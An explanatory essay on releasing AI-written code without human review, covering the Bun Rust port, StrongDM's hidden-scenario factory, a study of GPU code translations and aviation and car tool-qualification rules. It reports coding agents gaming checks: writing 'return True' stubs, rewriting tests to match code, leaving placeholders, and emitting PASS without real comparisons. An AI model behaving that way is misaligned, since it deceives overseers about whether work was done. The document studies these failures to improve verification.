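Agents checked the port with Bun's existing test suite, fixed whatever failed and ran the tests again. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests that make about 1.39 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they work whether Bun itself is in Zig or Rust. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests had run and that nobody had skipped or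 deleted any, then merged the new code into the project. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

Tests occasionally failed because of an improvement. One test gives Bun a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep and passes only if Bun returns an error. The Rust version uses less stack than the Zig version did, so it could read the file, and the test failed.

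The change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at 500 lines an hour would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Sumner read "a lot of the code" next to the Zig original, but not all of it, and spent much of the time checking that the reviewing agents were catching real differences.

### Nineteen faults after the merge

By 8 July, Bun's developers had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Bun's next full release had not come out yet, but the new code was already in wide use because Anthropic had included it in its coding agent, Claude Code, since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed that Claude Code included the new code by searching his own copy, where he found an unreleased Bun version number.

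Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. Here is one of them in simplified form, first in Zig and then in Rust:

`assert(insertStale(file) == expected)`

`debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)`

Each line adds a file to a list and checks that it is in the right place. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program adds the file every time. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in the version developers use for testing. In the version users get, the compiler removes the whole line, so the program never adds the file.

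| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rust removed the line that added a file to the list | Live page updates broke for some projects that use the React library |
| An old Zig helper ignored a leftover odd byte, but its Rust replacement stops the program | Bun crashed on some text files with an odd number of bytes |
| An agent left a placeholder of 64 for a size that had been 2,048 | Bun could handle only 270,272 file names instead of 8.4 million |
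| Zig processed colour codes before inserting package names, and Rust did so afterwards | An update command printed "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt" |

The placeholder should have been the easiest to catch, because a comment in the code described it as a stand-in for a later phase. It passed two reviewing agents and the whole test suite, presumably because no test used enough file names to trigger the failure seen in real projects.

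Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, but it counts only those that people noticed in the first eight weeks. To find more bugs, the developers ran 11 rounds of automated security review and set up a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many odd inputs. The fuzzer ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Some of those bugs may be older than the port. The coming version also fixes 128 bugs that people could reproduce in the last Zig release.

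### Why a port is the favourable case

GitHub, the code-hosting company, was more cautious in a port of similar size, moving the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes how the developers replaced the old program piece by piece, let the two languages call each other's code, and kept releasing new versions throughout. With this approach, each piece goes into use before the next one arrives, so a new fault has fewer possible causes. Sumner had rejected it because it requires temporary code to join the old and new code.

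Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the GitHub port to one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens. But people also reviewed the code, which arrived in 128 pull requests (proposed changes). The average request contained more than 6,000 lines of new Rust, which exceeds the 5,000-line change in Böckeler's test of what an engineer on call would agree to release. At 500 lines an hour, reading everything would have occupied almost three people full-time for the whole project, which is feasible for a team but not for one engineer.

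In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, GitHub's own account of the project, Toub (2026) says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists Shopify, X and Discord among the other companies that have rewritten large parts of their software or are doing so.

All these projects start with a working program, although not all of them aim to copy it exactly. In a faithful port, the old program defines behavior that a prompt would leave unspecified, so the model has far less to guess. Nobody had to tell the agents what Bun should do with a malformed file or an interrupted download, because its half a million lines of Zig already behaved in some way in those cases, and users depended on that behavior.

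A good test suite can check much of a rewrite's behavior even when the new code doesn't follow the old code's structure. Chacon used agents to build Grit, a Rust rewrite of the version-control program Git, and had them keep working until it passed Git's own suite of more than 42,000 tests. Chacon thinks these tests define fairly solidly how Git should behave.

Running the old program gives a still stronger check, because it can supply an answer for any input, including inputs that no test covers. A developer quoted by Willison (2026) ported the first stages of a JavaScript engine, which turn source text into a tree and then into simple instructions, from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust. The developer required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and reports no regressions. As in the Csmith tests of compilers, this works only if there is one correct output. Many programs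 have outputs that may reasonably differ, such as the results of long calculations with rounded numbers. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code add-on that allows for this by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and accepting differences up to a stated tolerance.

The agents also had to succeed only once, because Bun's developers kept the Rust files and now maintain them as they used to maintain the Zig code. According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the model was unavailable for a time after the US government imposed export controls. A team that had kept only its porting guide and planned to regenerate the program on demand would have been unable to do so during that time.

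### A software factory with hidden tests

New software has no predecessor to compare it with. StrongDM, a security company whose products control access to computer systems, has gone further than most in shipping such software unread. In July 2025 it set up a team of three and told it to write no code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's technology chief, gives a second rule: "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

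The team's first attempts went badly until it added tests, and then the agents found ways around the tests. McCarthy's example is `return true`. Suppose an agent has to write a function that decides whether someone may open a document, and every test uses a person who should be allowed in. This Python function passes them all:

`def may_open(person, document): return True`

A program that lets everyone in would pass tests that only include people who should be admitted. More careful tests would include people who should be refused. But an agent could also rewrite a test to match whatever the code did, because the tests were in the same place as the code.

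StrongDM's answer was to write scenarios and often store them where the coding agents could not see them. A scenario describes what a user does from start to finish. For example, an employee leaves the company on Friday and tries to open the budget on Monday. An agent that can't see this scenario cannot write code just to satisfy it. McCarthy compares the scenarios to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training and use to test a model.

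StrongDM's *The Principles* describes the process as a loop:

1. A person supplies a seed, which can be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program.
2. Agents write the software.
3. Other software runs it through the scenarios under conditions as close to real use as possible.
4. Some of the results go back to the agents, which revise the code.
5. The loop continues until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

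StrongDM's AI team needed to test software that manages accounts on services such as Slack and Google Drive, which would normally mean sending those services huge numbers of requests. The team instead had agents build imitations of six of the services, and it now runs thousands of scenarios an hour against them. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Each imitation also had to work with the popular software libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. These libraries are a useful check because people wrote them for the real service, without StrongDM's product in mind, but they can't reveal mistakes in behaviour they never use.

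Much of StrongDM's software contains language models itself, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. The team therefore runs scenarios repeatedly and has a model judge the results. Its measure, called satisfaction, is

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs

An average like this hides how failures are distributed across scenarios, a weakness that pass^k was designed to expose. If a team runs 100 scenarios ten times each and 990 runs succeed, satisfaction is 99%. The ten failures could be scattered at random, or they could all come from the scenario about the former employee, who would then get into the budget every time. The second case is far worse for a security product, and only the results for each scenario would reveal it.

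Hidden scenarios also become less informative with use. Each round of results tells the agents something about what the scenarios require, and the loop stops only when they pass. Passing after fifty rounds is therefore weaker evidence than passing on the first attempt. The programs for predicting late flights had a similar problem with the following year's data. The team would get a fairer estimate from a second set of scenarios that it ran once before each release and never used for feedback.

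Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it. Testing works partly because the tester makes different assumptions from the programmer, and two language models may make the same ones. The shared geometric mistake in Ron and colleagues' missile programs is good evidence that this happens. StrongDM's people choose and edit the scenarios, which adds some outside judgement, but the tests still miss any scenario nobody thought of.

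McCarthy gives no defect counts, satisfaction scores or comparison with code that people reviewed. Willison saw working demonstrations that the team had produced within three months. He was struck that the team had chosen security software for the experiment, and he doubted the economics. McCarthy suggests that each engineer should use at least $1,000 worth of tokens a day, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

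The team comes close to treating English as source code in its public release of Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of the factory. The release consists of three documents that specify Attractor in detail, with a note telling users to give the documents to a coding agent of their choice. Two users who do this may get programs that behave differently wherever the documents leave a choice open.

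### Tests for the tests

Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on writing readable programs, announced on 23 July 2026 that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", because he could not otherwise benefit from their speed. In the post, which Seemann (2026) quotes in *Releasing AI-generated software*, Martin says he surrounds the agents with constraints, including tests of small pieces of code, tests in structured English, measures of code quality and mutation testing.

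Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes a small deliberate error in the program and runs the tests again. If they still pass, they would also have missed that error in real code. Suppose a program admits people aged 18 or over:

`return age >= 18`

The tool changes `>=` to `>`. Both versions pass tests that try ages 10 and 40, although the altered one rejects anyone who is exactly 18. Because the tests miss this error, the programmer or agent knows to add a test for that age. Turner's add-on for Claude Code plants defects for the same purpose. The technique finds gaps in the tests for existing code, but it cannot reveal that the program should also have asked for proof of age, because there is no line to alter.

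By 12 October, Seemann noted that Martin had "walked back on his harness use" (a harness is the tools and checks around an agent). Seemann does not describe the change, and it may not mean that Martin has gone back to reading code. Martin's original statement is best taken as one experienced programmer's practice in July, and he gave no error rates to support his confidence.

### One accepted program in six

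In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured what one kind of automatic check misses. They had three downloadable models translate 30 small scientific programs between three ways of programming GPUs and other parallel hardware. Two agent systems did the translating, and each used feedback from the check to repair its output. The check accepted a program if it compiled, ran to the end without crashing and did not print a word such as FAIL.

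This check accepted 700 of the 999 programs that the researchers could examine. They then gave the original programs and the translations' output to a model with stricter instructions, which included looking for signs that a program had not done the work at all. The model rejected 117 of the 700, or one in six.

| Fault | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder code | 31 | The program only fills its output with zeros |
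| Numerical error | 28 | Values in an image are wrong by as much as 255 |
| Missing check | 25 | The program prints PASS without comparing its results with anything |
| Wrong setting | 12 | The program uses 0.3 where the test asked for 0.001 |
| Indexing or memory error | 9 | The program ignores one dimension of the data |
| Faulty random numbers | 4 | Many items share a seed that each should have had separately |
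| Main calculation never ran | 2 | The reported running time is not a number |
| Other | 6 | |

Placeholders are at the top of the list, and they are the same shortcut as the stubs in the Bun port and StrongDM's `return true`. An agent that must pass a check will sometimes write only enough code to pass it. The 25 programs with missing checks are more worrying because the test was part of the program being translated, and the agents left out the code that compared the results with a reference. Sumner's tests, by contrast, were separate from the code being translated, and Sumner made sure they ran.

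The stricter check was itself a model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so 117 is an estimate. The same model had produced a third of the translations, but there is no sign that it favoured them, since it rejected 24% of its own accepted programs and 13% of those from the other two models. Shen and colleagues stress that it never approved a program that the first check had rejected, but it was instructed to treat any reported failure as final, so this agreement is weak evidence. Many of the faults it found have obvious signs, such as output that is all zeros, which a person could confirm quickly.

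The one-in-six figure applies to a weak check, which detects only a crash or the word FAIL and doesn't distinguish a correct answer from no answer. The figure should not be applied to a suite like Bun's. With a stronger check, the remaining faults are likely to be rarer and harder to spot, like the missing line in `debug_assert!`.

### How well reviewers catch defects

There are few good measurements of how well code review works. Seemann refers to research that found it to be one of the more effective ways of catching bugs, and adds that some bugs always slip through. That research examined code written by people, whose mistakes may be easier for other people to recognise than a language model's.

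Figures for AI-written code usually don't count its faults. In May 2025, Microsoft began an experiment with GitHub's coding agent on the central code of .NET, its programming platform. Of the agent's pull requests, 67.9% succeeded, compared with 87.1% of those from Microsoft's own staff. But a request can fail even when its code is sound, because nobody wants the change or because someone has a better one. The percentages also don't measure how many faults were in the requests that succeeded.

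In the Bun port, reviewing agents found faults in code that compiled and looked right. At least 19 other faults each got past two reviewing agents, the full test suite and Sumner's own reading. The agents' success rate can't be calculated because Sumner doesn't give the total number of faults they caught.

A team could measure its reviewers the way mutation testing measures tests, by planting known faults in code due for review and counting how many the reviewers find. If people found 60 of 100 faults, models found 80, and together they found 95, the team would have reason to keep both. If people found nothing that the models had missed, having people read the code would be hard to justify. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and the 117 rejected translations and Bun's 19 regressions would be good examples to copy.

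### Who answers for unread code

Seemann first responded to Martin's post by asking how anyone can know that unread code is correct, but on reflection decided that this was an old programmer's reflex. People have always misread code, approved it and released it with errors. They also forget to write tests, which leaves programs underspecified without anyone noticing. Seemann therefore considers it unfair to demand perfection from a process that relies entirely on language models. As with self-driving cars, the new process only needs to make fewer errors than the old one. Seemann argues that nothing in principle prevents this, but does not claim that it has happened yet.

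This is a fair standard, but a team can apply it only if it knows both error rates. It also matters whether reading and testing miss the same faults. A scientific program that fills its output with zeros passed the automatic check, but anyone who looked at the program would see the problem at once. The faulty `debug_assert!` line looks just like the correct Zig, but a single test of the version that users get could have exposed it. Because each method is unreliable, a team has reason to use both where errors would be serious. It can reasonably drop one if the other has already caught nearly everything that the first would have found.

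Even a lower error rate leaves some errors, and Seemann's other argument is about who is responsible for them. Many are harmless or easy to fix, such as a misplaced button or a wrongly calculated discount, but others do serious harm. Seemann's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients fatal overdoses. He imagines a developer telling a court in such a case that a language model wrote the bug, and the judge replying that the court can sentence only a person, not a model, and that the developer signed off on the release.

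Seemann expects people to take the risk anyway. In June 2026, Denmark's traffic authority approved Tesla's self-driving system on condition that the person behind the wheel remains responsible for the car. A developer who releases unread code would similarly be responsible for decisions that a machine makes too quickly to follow. But the driver can see the road, whereas a developer who has read neither the code nor the tests has little to go on except a score.

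Stanford Law School's article applies the same concern to companies. A customer who asks how StrongDM's software was made could truthfully be told that agents wrote it, other agents tested it on imitation services, and the satisfaction score was high enough. Few customers could judge whether that is acceptable, because no general standard sets a sufficient score. Aviation and car makers, by contrast, do have rules for tools whose output nobody checks. Software companies still use the contract terms that disclaimed liability when people wrote and reviewed every line. The article suggests that a confident company could offer a warranty based on its satisfaction scores or the number of scenarios it tests. No company had done so at the time, and one reason the article gives is that insurers had no category for software that nobody had read.

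## What aviation and car standards ask of a tool whose output is not checked

Aircraft engineers used programs that write other programs long before language models existed, and since 1992 they have had rules about when someone must check the results. The current rules, published in December 2011, are in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330, its companion on tools. In its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them as one way, though not the only one, to show that aircraft software meets its regulations.

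### When an aircraft tool needs qualifying

DO-178C requires many activities, such as comparing source code with the design and testing the finished program. Before a tool can take over one of these activities with nobody verifying its output, the team must qualify the tool by supplying evidence that it is dependable enough for that job. The standard's aim, quoted in *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), is "confidence at least equivalent to that of" the activity the tool replaces.

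Whether a tool needs qualification depends on how a team uses it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that a tool needs no qualification if engineers independently verify its output. Aerospace projects usually leave their compilers unqualified because tests of the finished software also check the compiler's output.

A tool that needs qualification gets one of five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how much harm the aircraft software could do and on whether the tool could put an error into it or only miss one.

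| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool that could insert an error | Checking tool that also justifies dropping other work | Checking tool that could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-5 has 14 objectives. The team must write down what it needs from the tool, show that the installed tool does it, and consider whether any known bugs matter. The team needs no information about how the developer built the tool. At TQL-4, the developer must also describe every function of the tool in written requirements and test them all. TQL-3 adds checks of the tool's own source code. TQL-2 adds a review of the outside components the tool relies on, such as routines for handling files. TQL-1 requires tests of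 those components too, bringing the total to 76 objectives.

The existing tool most like a code-writing model is an autocode generator, which turns engineers' diagrams into source code. If the code is for level A software and nobody compares it with the diagrams, the generator must be qualified to TQL-1, and a language model used in the same way would have to be too. If engineers carried out every review and test of the model's code that DO-178C requires, the model would need no qualification, however random its output.

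A language model would probably fail to qualify at TQL-1. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that a qualified generator's requirements define all its rules for translating input into code, so that engineers can verify the rules and then test whether the tool follows them. No such list of rules exists for a language model, and nobody could write one for English prompts, because they have no fixed meaning. Reviewing the source code would not help much either, because the program that runs a model is small and nearly everything that determines the output is in the weights.

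### How much repeatability the rules require

DO-178B, the 1992 version, allowed teams to qualify only deterministic tools, defined as those that "produce the same output for the same input data" in the same environment. A research report for the FAA on software development tools found that companies did not know how to show that a tool met this definition, and concluded that the requirement did not seem realistically testable.

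The FAA had already relaxed the definition of a deterministic tool in an order to its staff. A tool's output could vary if someone showed that every possible variation was correct. The order's example is a drawing tool that stores the parts of a diagram in a sequence the user can't control, so the same diagram may produce differently arranged output. But tools that affect the final program on the aircraft still had to meet the strict definition.

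Van Doren's imaginary compiler, which picks registers at random but always preserves the program's behaviour, would meet the relaxed definition but fail the strict one. Djinnlang's arrangement comes close to meeting the relaxed definition, since every program it accepts must give the same answers. A batch-invariant server could meet the strict one as long as the model, hardware and settings stayed the same. Determinism still matters under DO-330, where even for a TQL-5 tool the team's plan should cover how it will ensure determinism, according to the forum's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020). But this is one item in a long plan, and among the easier ones for a language model.

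### Qualifying the checker instead

A team can also leave the generator unqualified and qualify a tool that checks its output. The consultant Frédéric Pothon works through several such arrangements in *Dissimilar tools* (2015). In one, an unqualified generator writes the code that will run on the aircraft, a second generator writes its own version, and a checker compares the two. The second generator and the checker together need only TQL-5, even for level A software, because they can miss an error in the aircraft's code but can't insert one.

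This saves less work than it seems to. The team may skip only the parts of the source-code review that the checker covers, and must still do all the usual testing. A comparison of source code can't establish how long the program may take to run or how much stack it may use, so engineers must analyse those separately. GPT-6 Astra's first compressor, for example, passed every proof check and then ran out of stack. According to Pothon, the method has worked well for simple output such as configuration files, whose full content engineers can define precisely. For more complex code, they need a mixture of qualified tools and manual review.

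The generator and checker must also be unlikely to make the same mistake. DO-330 suggests having different people develop them or using different technical methods. Pothon adds that they can't share code libraries, and that even writing them in the same programming language may make them too similar, because they may share a faulty compiler. Two language models trained on overlapping text would hardly meet this standard, but a language model and a proof checker would be much more likely to, since they work in entirely different ways.

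Pothon's analysis is one expert's opinion, and certification authorities may reach different conclusions. The forum had discussed the subject, but its members could not agree on a paper.

### How car makers rate a tool

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, gives each use of a tool a tool confidence level (TCL). According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), two ratings determine this level: whether an error in the tool could affect safety, and how likely the developers are to prevent or detect such an error.

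| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that someone or something would catch it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the other levels, a team can point to experience of using the tool, assess its developer's process, test the tool, or use one built to a safety standard. For the most dangerous functions in a car, ISO 26262 favours the last two. The developers of the driving system used an existing tool to find violations of safety rules and chose to test it on a set of examples.

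The two standards differ mainly in how they treat partial checks. DO-178C has no category for partly verified output, although engineers can divide the verification among several methods. ISO 26262 has a middle category, TCL2. The same language model could be at TCL3 if its code went straight into a car's brakes and at TCL1 if thorough reviews and tests came first. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) warns that other methods may not easily catch the errors of machine-learning tools, which would put those tools at TCL2 or TCL3. Engineers have to judge whether their confidence in catching errors is "high", "medium" or "low", and two of them could disagree about the same test suite. Measuring how often the checks miss errors would give them a figure to discuss.

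### Recent work on language models

Few published works apply these rules to models that write code. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which covers software that controls physical machines, argues that such models would need the strictest qualification because their code might contain bugs. It also notes that each new version of a tool needs requalifying, which is slow and expensive, while new models come out often.

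New versions are a serious difficulty, but the claim about the strictest category is too broad. It holds for a model whose code goes into the most critical software unchecked. If engineers verified the code, DO-178C would not require the model to be qualified, just as it doesn't require qualification for most compilers.

*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant for car software, tested on 822 functions in C and C++. The researchers scored its code and older human-written production code against the same coding rules. Their automatic checkers look only for patterns in the text, and the researchers state that production use would require established tools. A function can follow every coding rule and still calculate the wrong speed, so even a perfect score would not show that the code is correct. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models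 (LLMs)* (2025) compares models by how well their code follows MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical systems.

### Counting clean runs

Another way to justify using a tool's output unchecked is to test the tool many times and find no failures. Suppose it fails at a constant rate p, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

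(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

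A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team would then need about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Adler and Tang's compression method recovered all 150 of their files on a second laptop. By the 3/n rule, that result is consistent with a failure rate as high as 2%, even if the files were typical of what people would want to compress.

The runs must be independent. Sending one prompt to a batch-invariant server 30,000 times counts as only one run, because every output is the same. The runs must also resemble the tasks people will give the tool. If 29,900 of the runs were requests for sorting functions and 100 were requests for encryption, the bound for encryption alone would be 3%.

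Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. If the test misses a share m of the failures, the bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(n(1 − m)). A test suite that misses half the failures doubles the bound, so 30,000 clean runs would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000.

### Why testing cannot show a rate of one in a billion

Thirty thousand runs are feasible for many tasks, but aviation has much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy running, 114,155 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. By the 3/n rule,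 showing that the failure rate is no higher than the limit would take about three times as long, with no failures in that time.

Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined whether engineers could predict reliability from how quickly they were removing bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing, so nobody could confirm that the trend had continued that far. The same caution applies to forecasts that language models will become as reliable as compilers.

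Voting among several programs doesn't remove the difficulty, because testing can't show that their errors are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent, yet a team that tested for a hundred years would probably never see a joint failure.

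Butler and Finelli's conclusion has an exception that matters for language models. The difficulty of testing depends on how often the software runs, and flight software may process ten inputs a second. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, waiting for a failure at the same reliability target would take 16 days. Language models are also much cheaper to run in large numbers than aircraft computers. But someone has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

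Littlewood and Strigini (1993) were responding to similar targets. They argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability required of critical software was often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. In a later look back, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper. A short calculation shows how little a clean record can promise. Suppose someone starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. If the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another t hours is

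t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

A proof, a careful development process or a long record with a similar system can improve these odds by giving someone reason to start with a more favourable view. Standards such as DO-178C therefore specify how teams must develop and verify software, instead of relying on a measured failure rate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels of reliability engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

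### When the count starts again

A tool's record of error-free output applies only to the version that produced it. Under DO-330, a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the version, the requirements and the working environment stay the same. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the effects and repeat any affected checks. With an ordinary tool, engineers can compare the old and new source code, and a change to the printing menu is unlikely to affect the calculations. Retraining a language model can change billions of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights which tasks will be affected, so the safest assumption is that the count of error-free outputs restarts at zero.

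Most of the work is in judging the results. Checking 30,000 outputs at ten minutes each would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Anthropic gave two months' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer who had to rebuild such a record in that time would need about 15 full-time checkers.

A new kind of task also restarts the count, even with the same model, because the old runs no longer represent the model's work. Changes to the server can matter too, since a different number format alone can turn right answers into wrong ones. The version a team tests must therefore include the serving software, the number format and any standing instructions, as well as the weights.

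Teams can reduce the work by reusing test tasks with automatic checks. Reused tests become less informative, as StrongDM's hidden scenarios do, so teams still need some new tasks for each release.

### A generator and a checker

Most teams will combine a model that makes some mistakes with a check that catches most of them. Suppose a model produces N outputs, a share f are faulty, and the checker misses a share m of the faulty ones. The number of faults that get through is N × f × m. For 10,000 outputs, a fault rate of 5% and a miss rate of one tenth, that is

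10,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 50

The model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are faulty, and the checker catches 450 of the faulty ones. If the checker never rejects a good output, people receive 9,550 outputs, of which 50, or about one in 190, are faulty.

More faults get through if the model and the checker make the same errors. Suppose 100 of the 500 faults come from an error that both make. The checker misses all 100, plus a tenth of the other 400, so 140 faults get through. A team that had measured the checker only on mistakes from other sources would still expect 50.

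For the overall rate to fall to 1 in 10,000 with the same model, the checker could miss no more than 1 fault in 500. By the 3/n rule, the team could show this by testing the checker on about 1,500 faulty outputs, if it caught them all. Since only 5% of the model's outputs are faulty, the team would have to produce about 30,000 outputs to get that many. Testing the whole system directly would take the same number of runs, and testing the checker would also require someone to find the faults by a more reliable method.

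Planting faults, as in mutation testing, takes much less work, but the measured miss rate then applies only to faults like the planted ones. A better model would also help. If it made faults in 0.5% of outputs instead of 5%, five would get through instead of 50 at the same miss rate. But the miss rate might rise, because the remaining faults are likely to be the hardest to notice.

For aircraft software, even a very low average error rate may not be enough. A team usually generates a control program once, saves it and installs it on many aircraft. If that program is faulty, every aircraft carries the same fault.

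### What a tool would have to meet

The aviation and car rules, together with the statistics, suggest five requirements for using a model's output without reading it. The first is to decide what failure rate is tolerable, because that determines how strong the other evidence must be. Fifty faults in 10,000 product descriptions might be acceptable, but the same rate in medicine labels would not be.

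| Requirement | For code today | For prose today |
|---|---|---|
| A tolerable failure rate, set by the possible harm | Aviation and car standards grade software by harm, but most other teams state no limit | Rarely stated |
| A fixed version | Possible with a downloaded model and fixed server settings; hosted models get replaced | The same |
| A stated range of use | Possible for narrow jobs such as faithful ports; uncommon for general coding assistants | Possible for standard letters and forms; uncommon elsewhere |
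| A check with a measured miss rate | Proof checkers are strong within their specifications; teams can measure their tests but seldom publish the results | Mostly limited to details that software can compare with a record |
| Monitoring after release | Common, through crash reports and bug reports | Weak, because a false sentence does not crash |

Code can meet all five requirements in some narrow cases, though few teams document that they do. A team porting an old program could save the new code, limit its use to what the old program did, compare the two programs on millions of inputs, plant faults to measure how many the comparison catches, and keep watching for regressions. Bun's developers did much of this, but they didn't set a tolerable error rate in advance.

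There is no general check for prose. Even Laban and colleagues' scoring programs each covered a single field and needed an original document for comparison. Safety certification paperwork has the same problem. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) considers using language models to draft analyses of how a processor might fail. It rejects using models alone because they could invent evidence, and instead proposes grounding them in a database that links each requirement to its implementation, tests, resulting evidence and the relevant clause of ISO 26262. Such a database can expose a missing or invented link, but an engineer still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

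The same division exists in everyday documents. If a model writes letters to a bank's customers, ordinary software can compare every name, date and balance with the bank's records and block any letter that doesn't match. It can't as easily tell whether "You do not need to take any action" is true for a particular customer. The bank could restrict the model to a list of approved sentences, each with a rule for when it applies. That would make the letters much easier to check, but the bank could then produce them with an ordinary template instead of a model.
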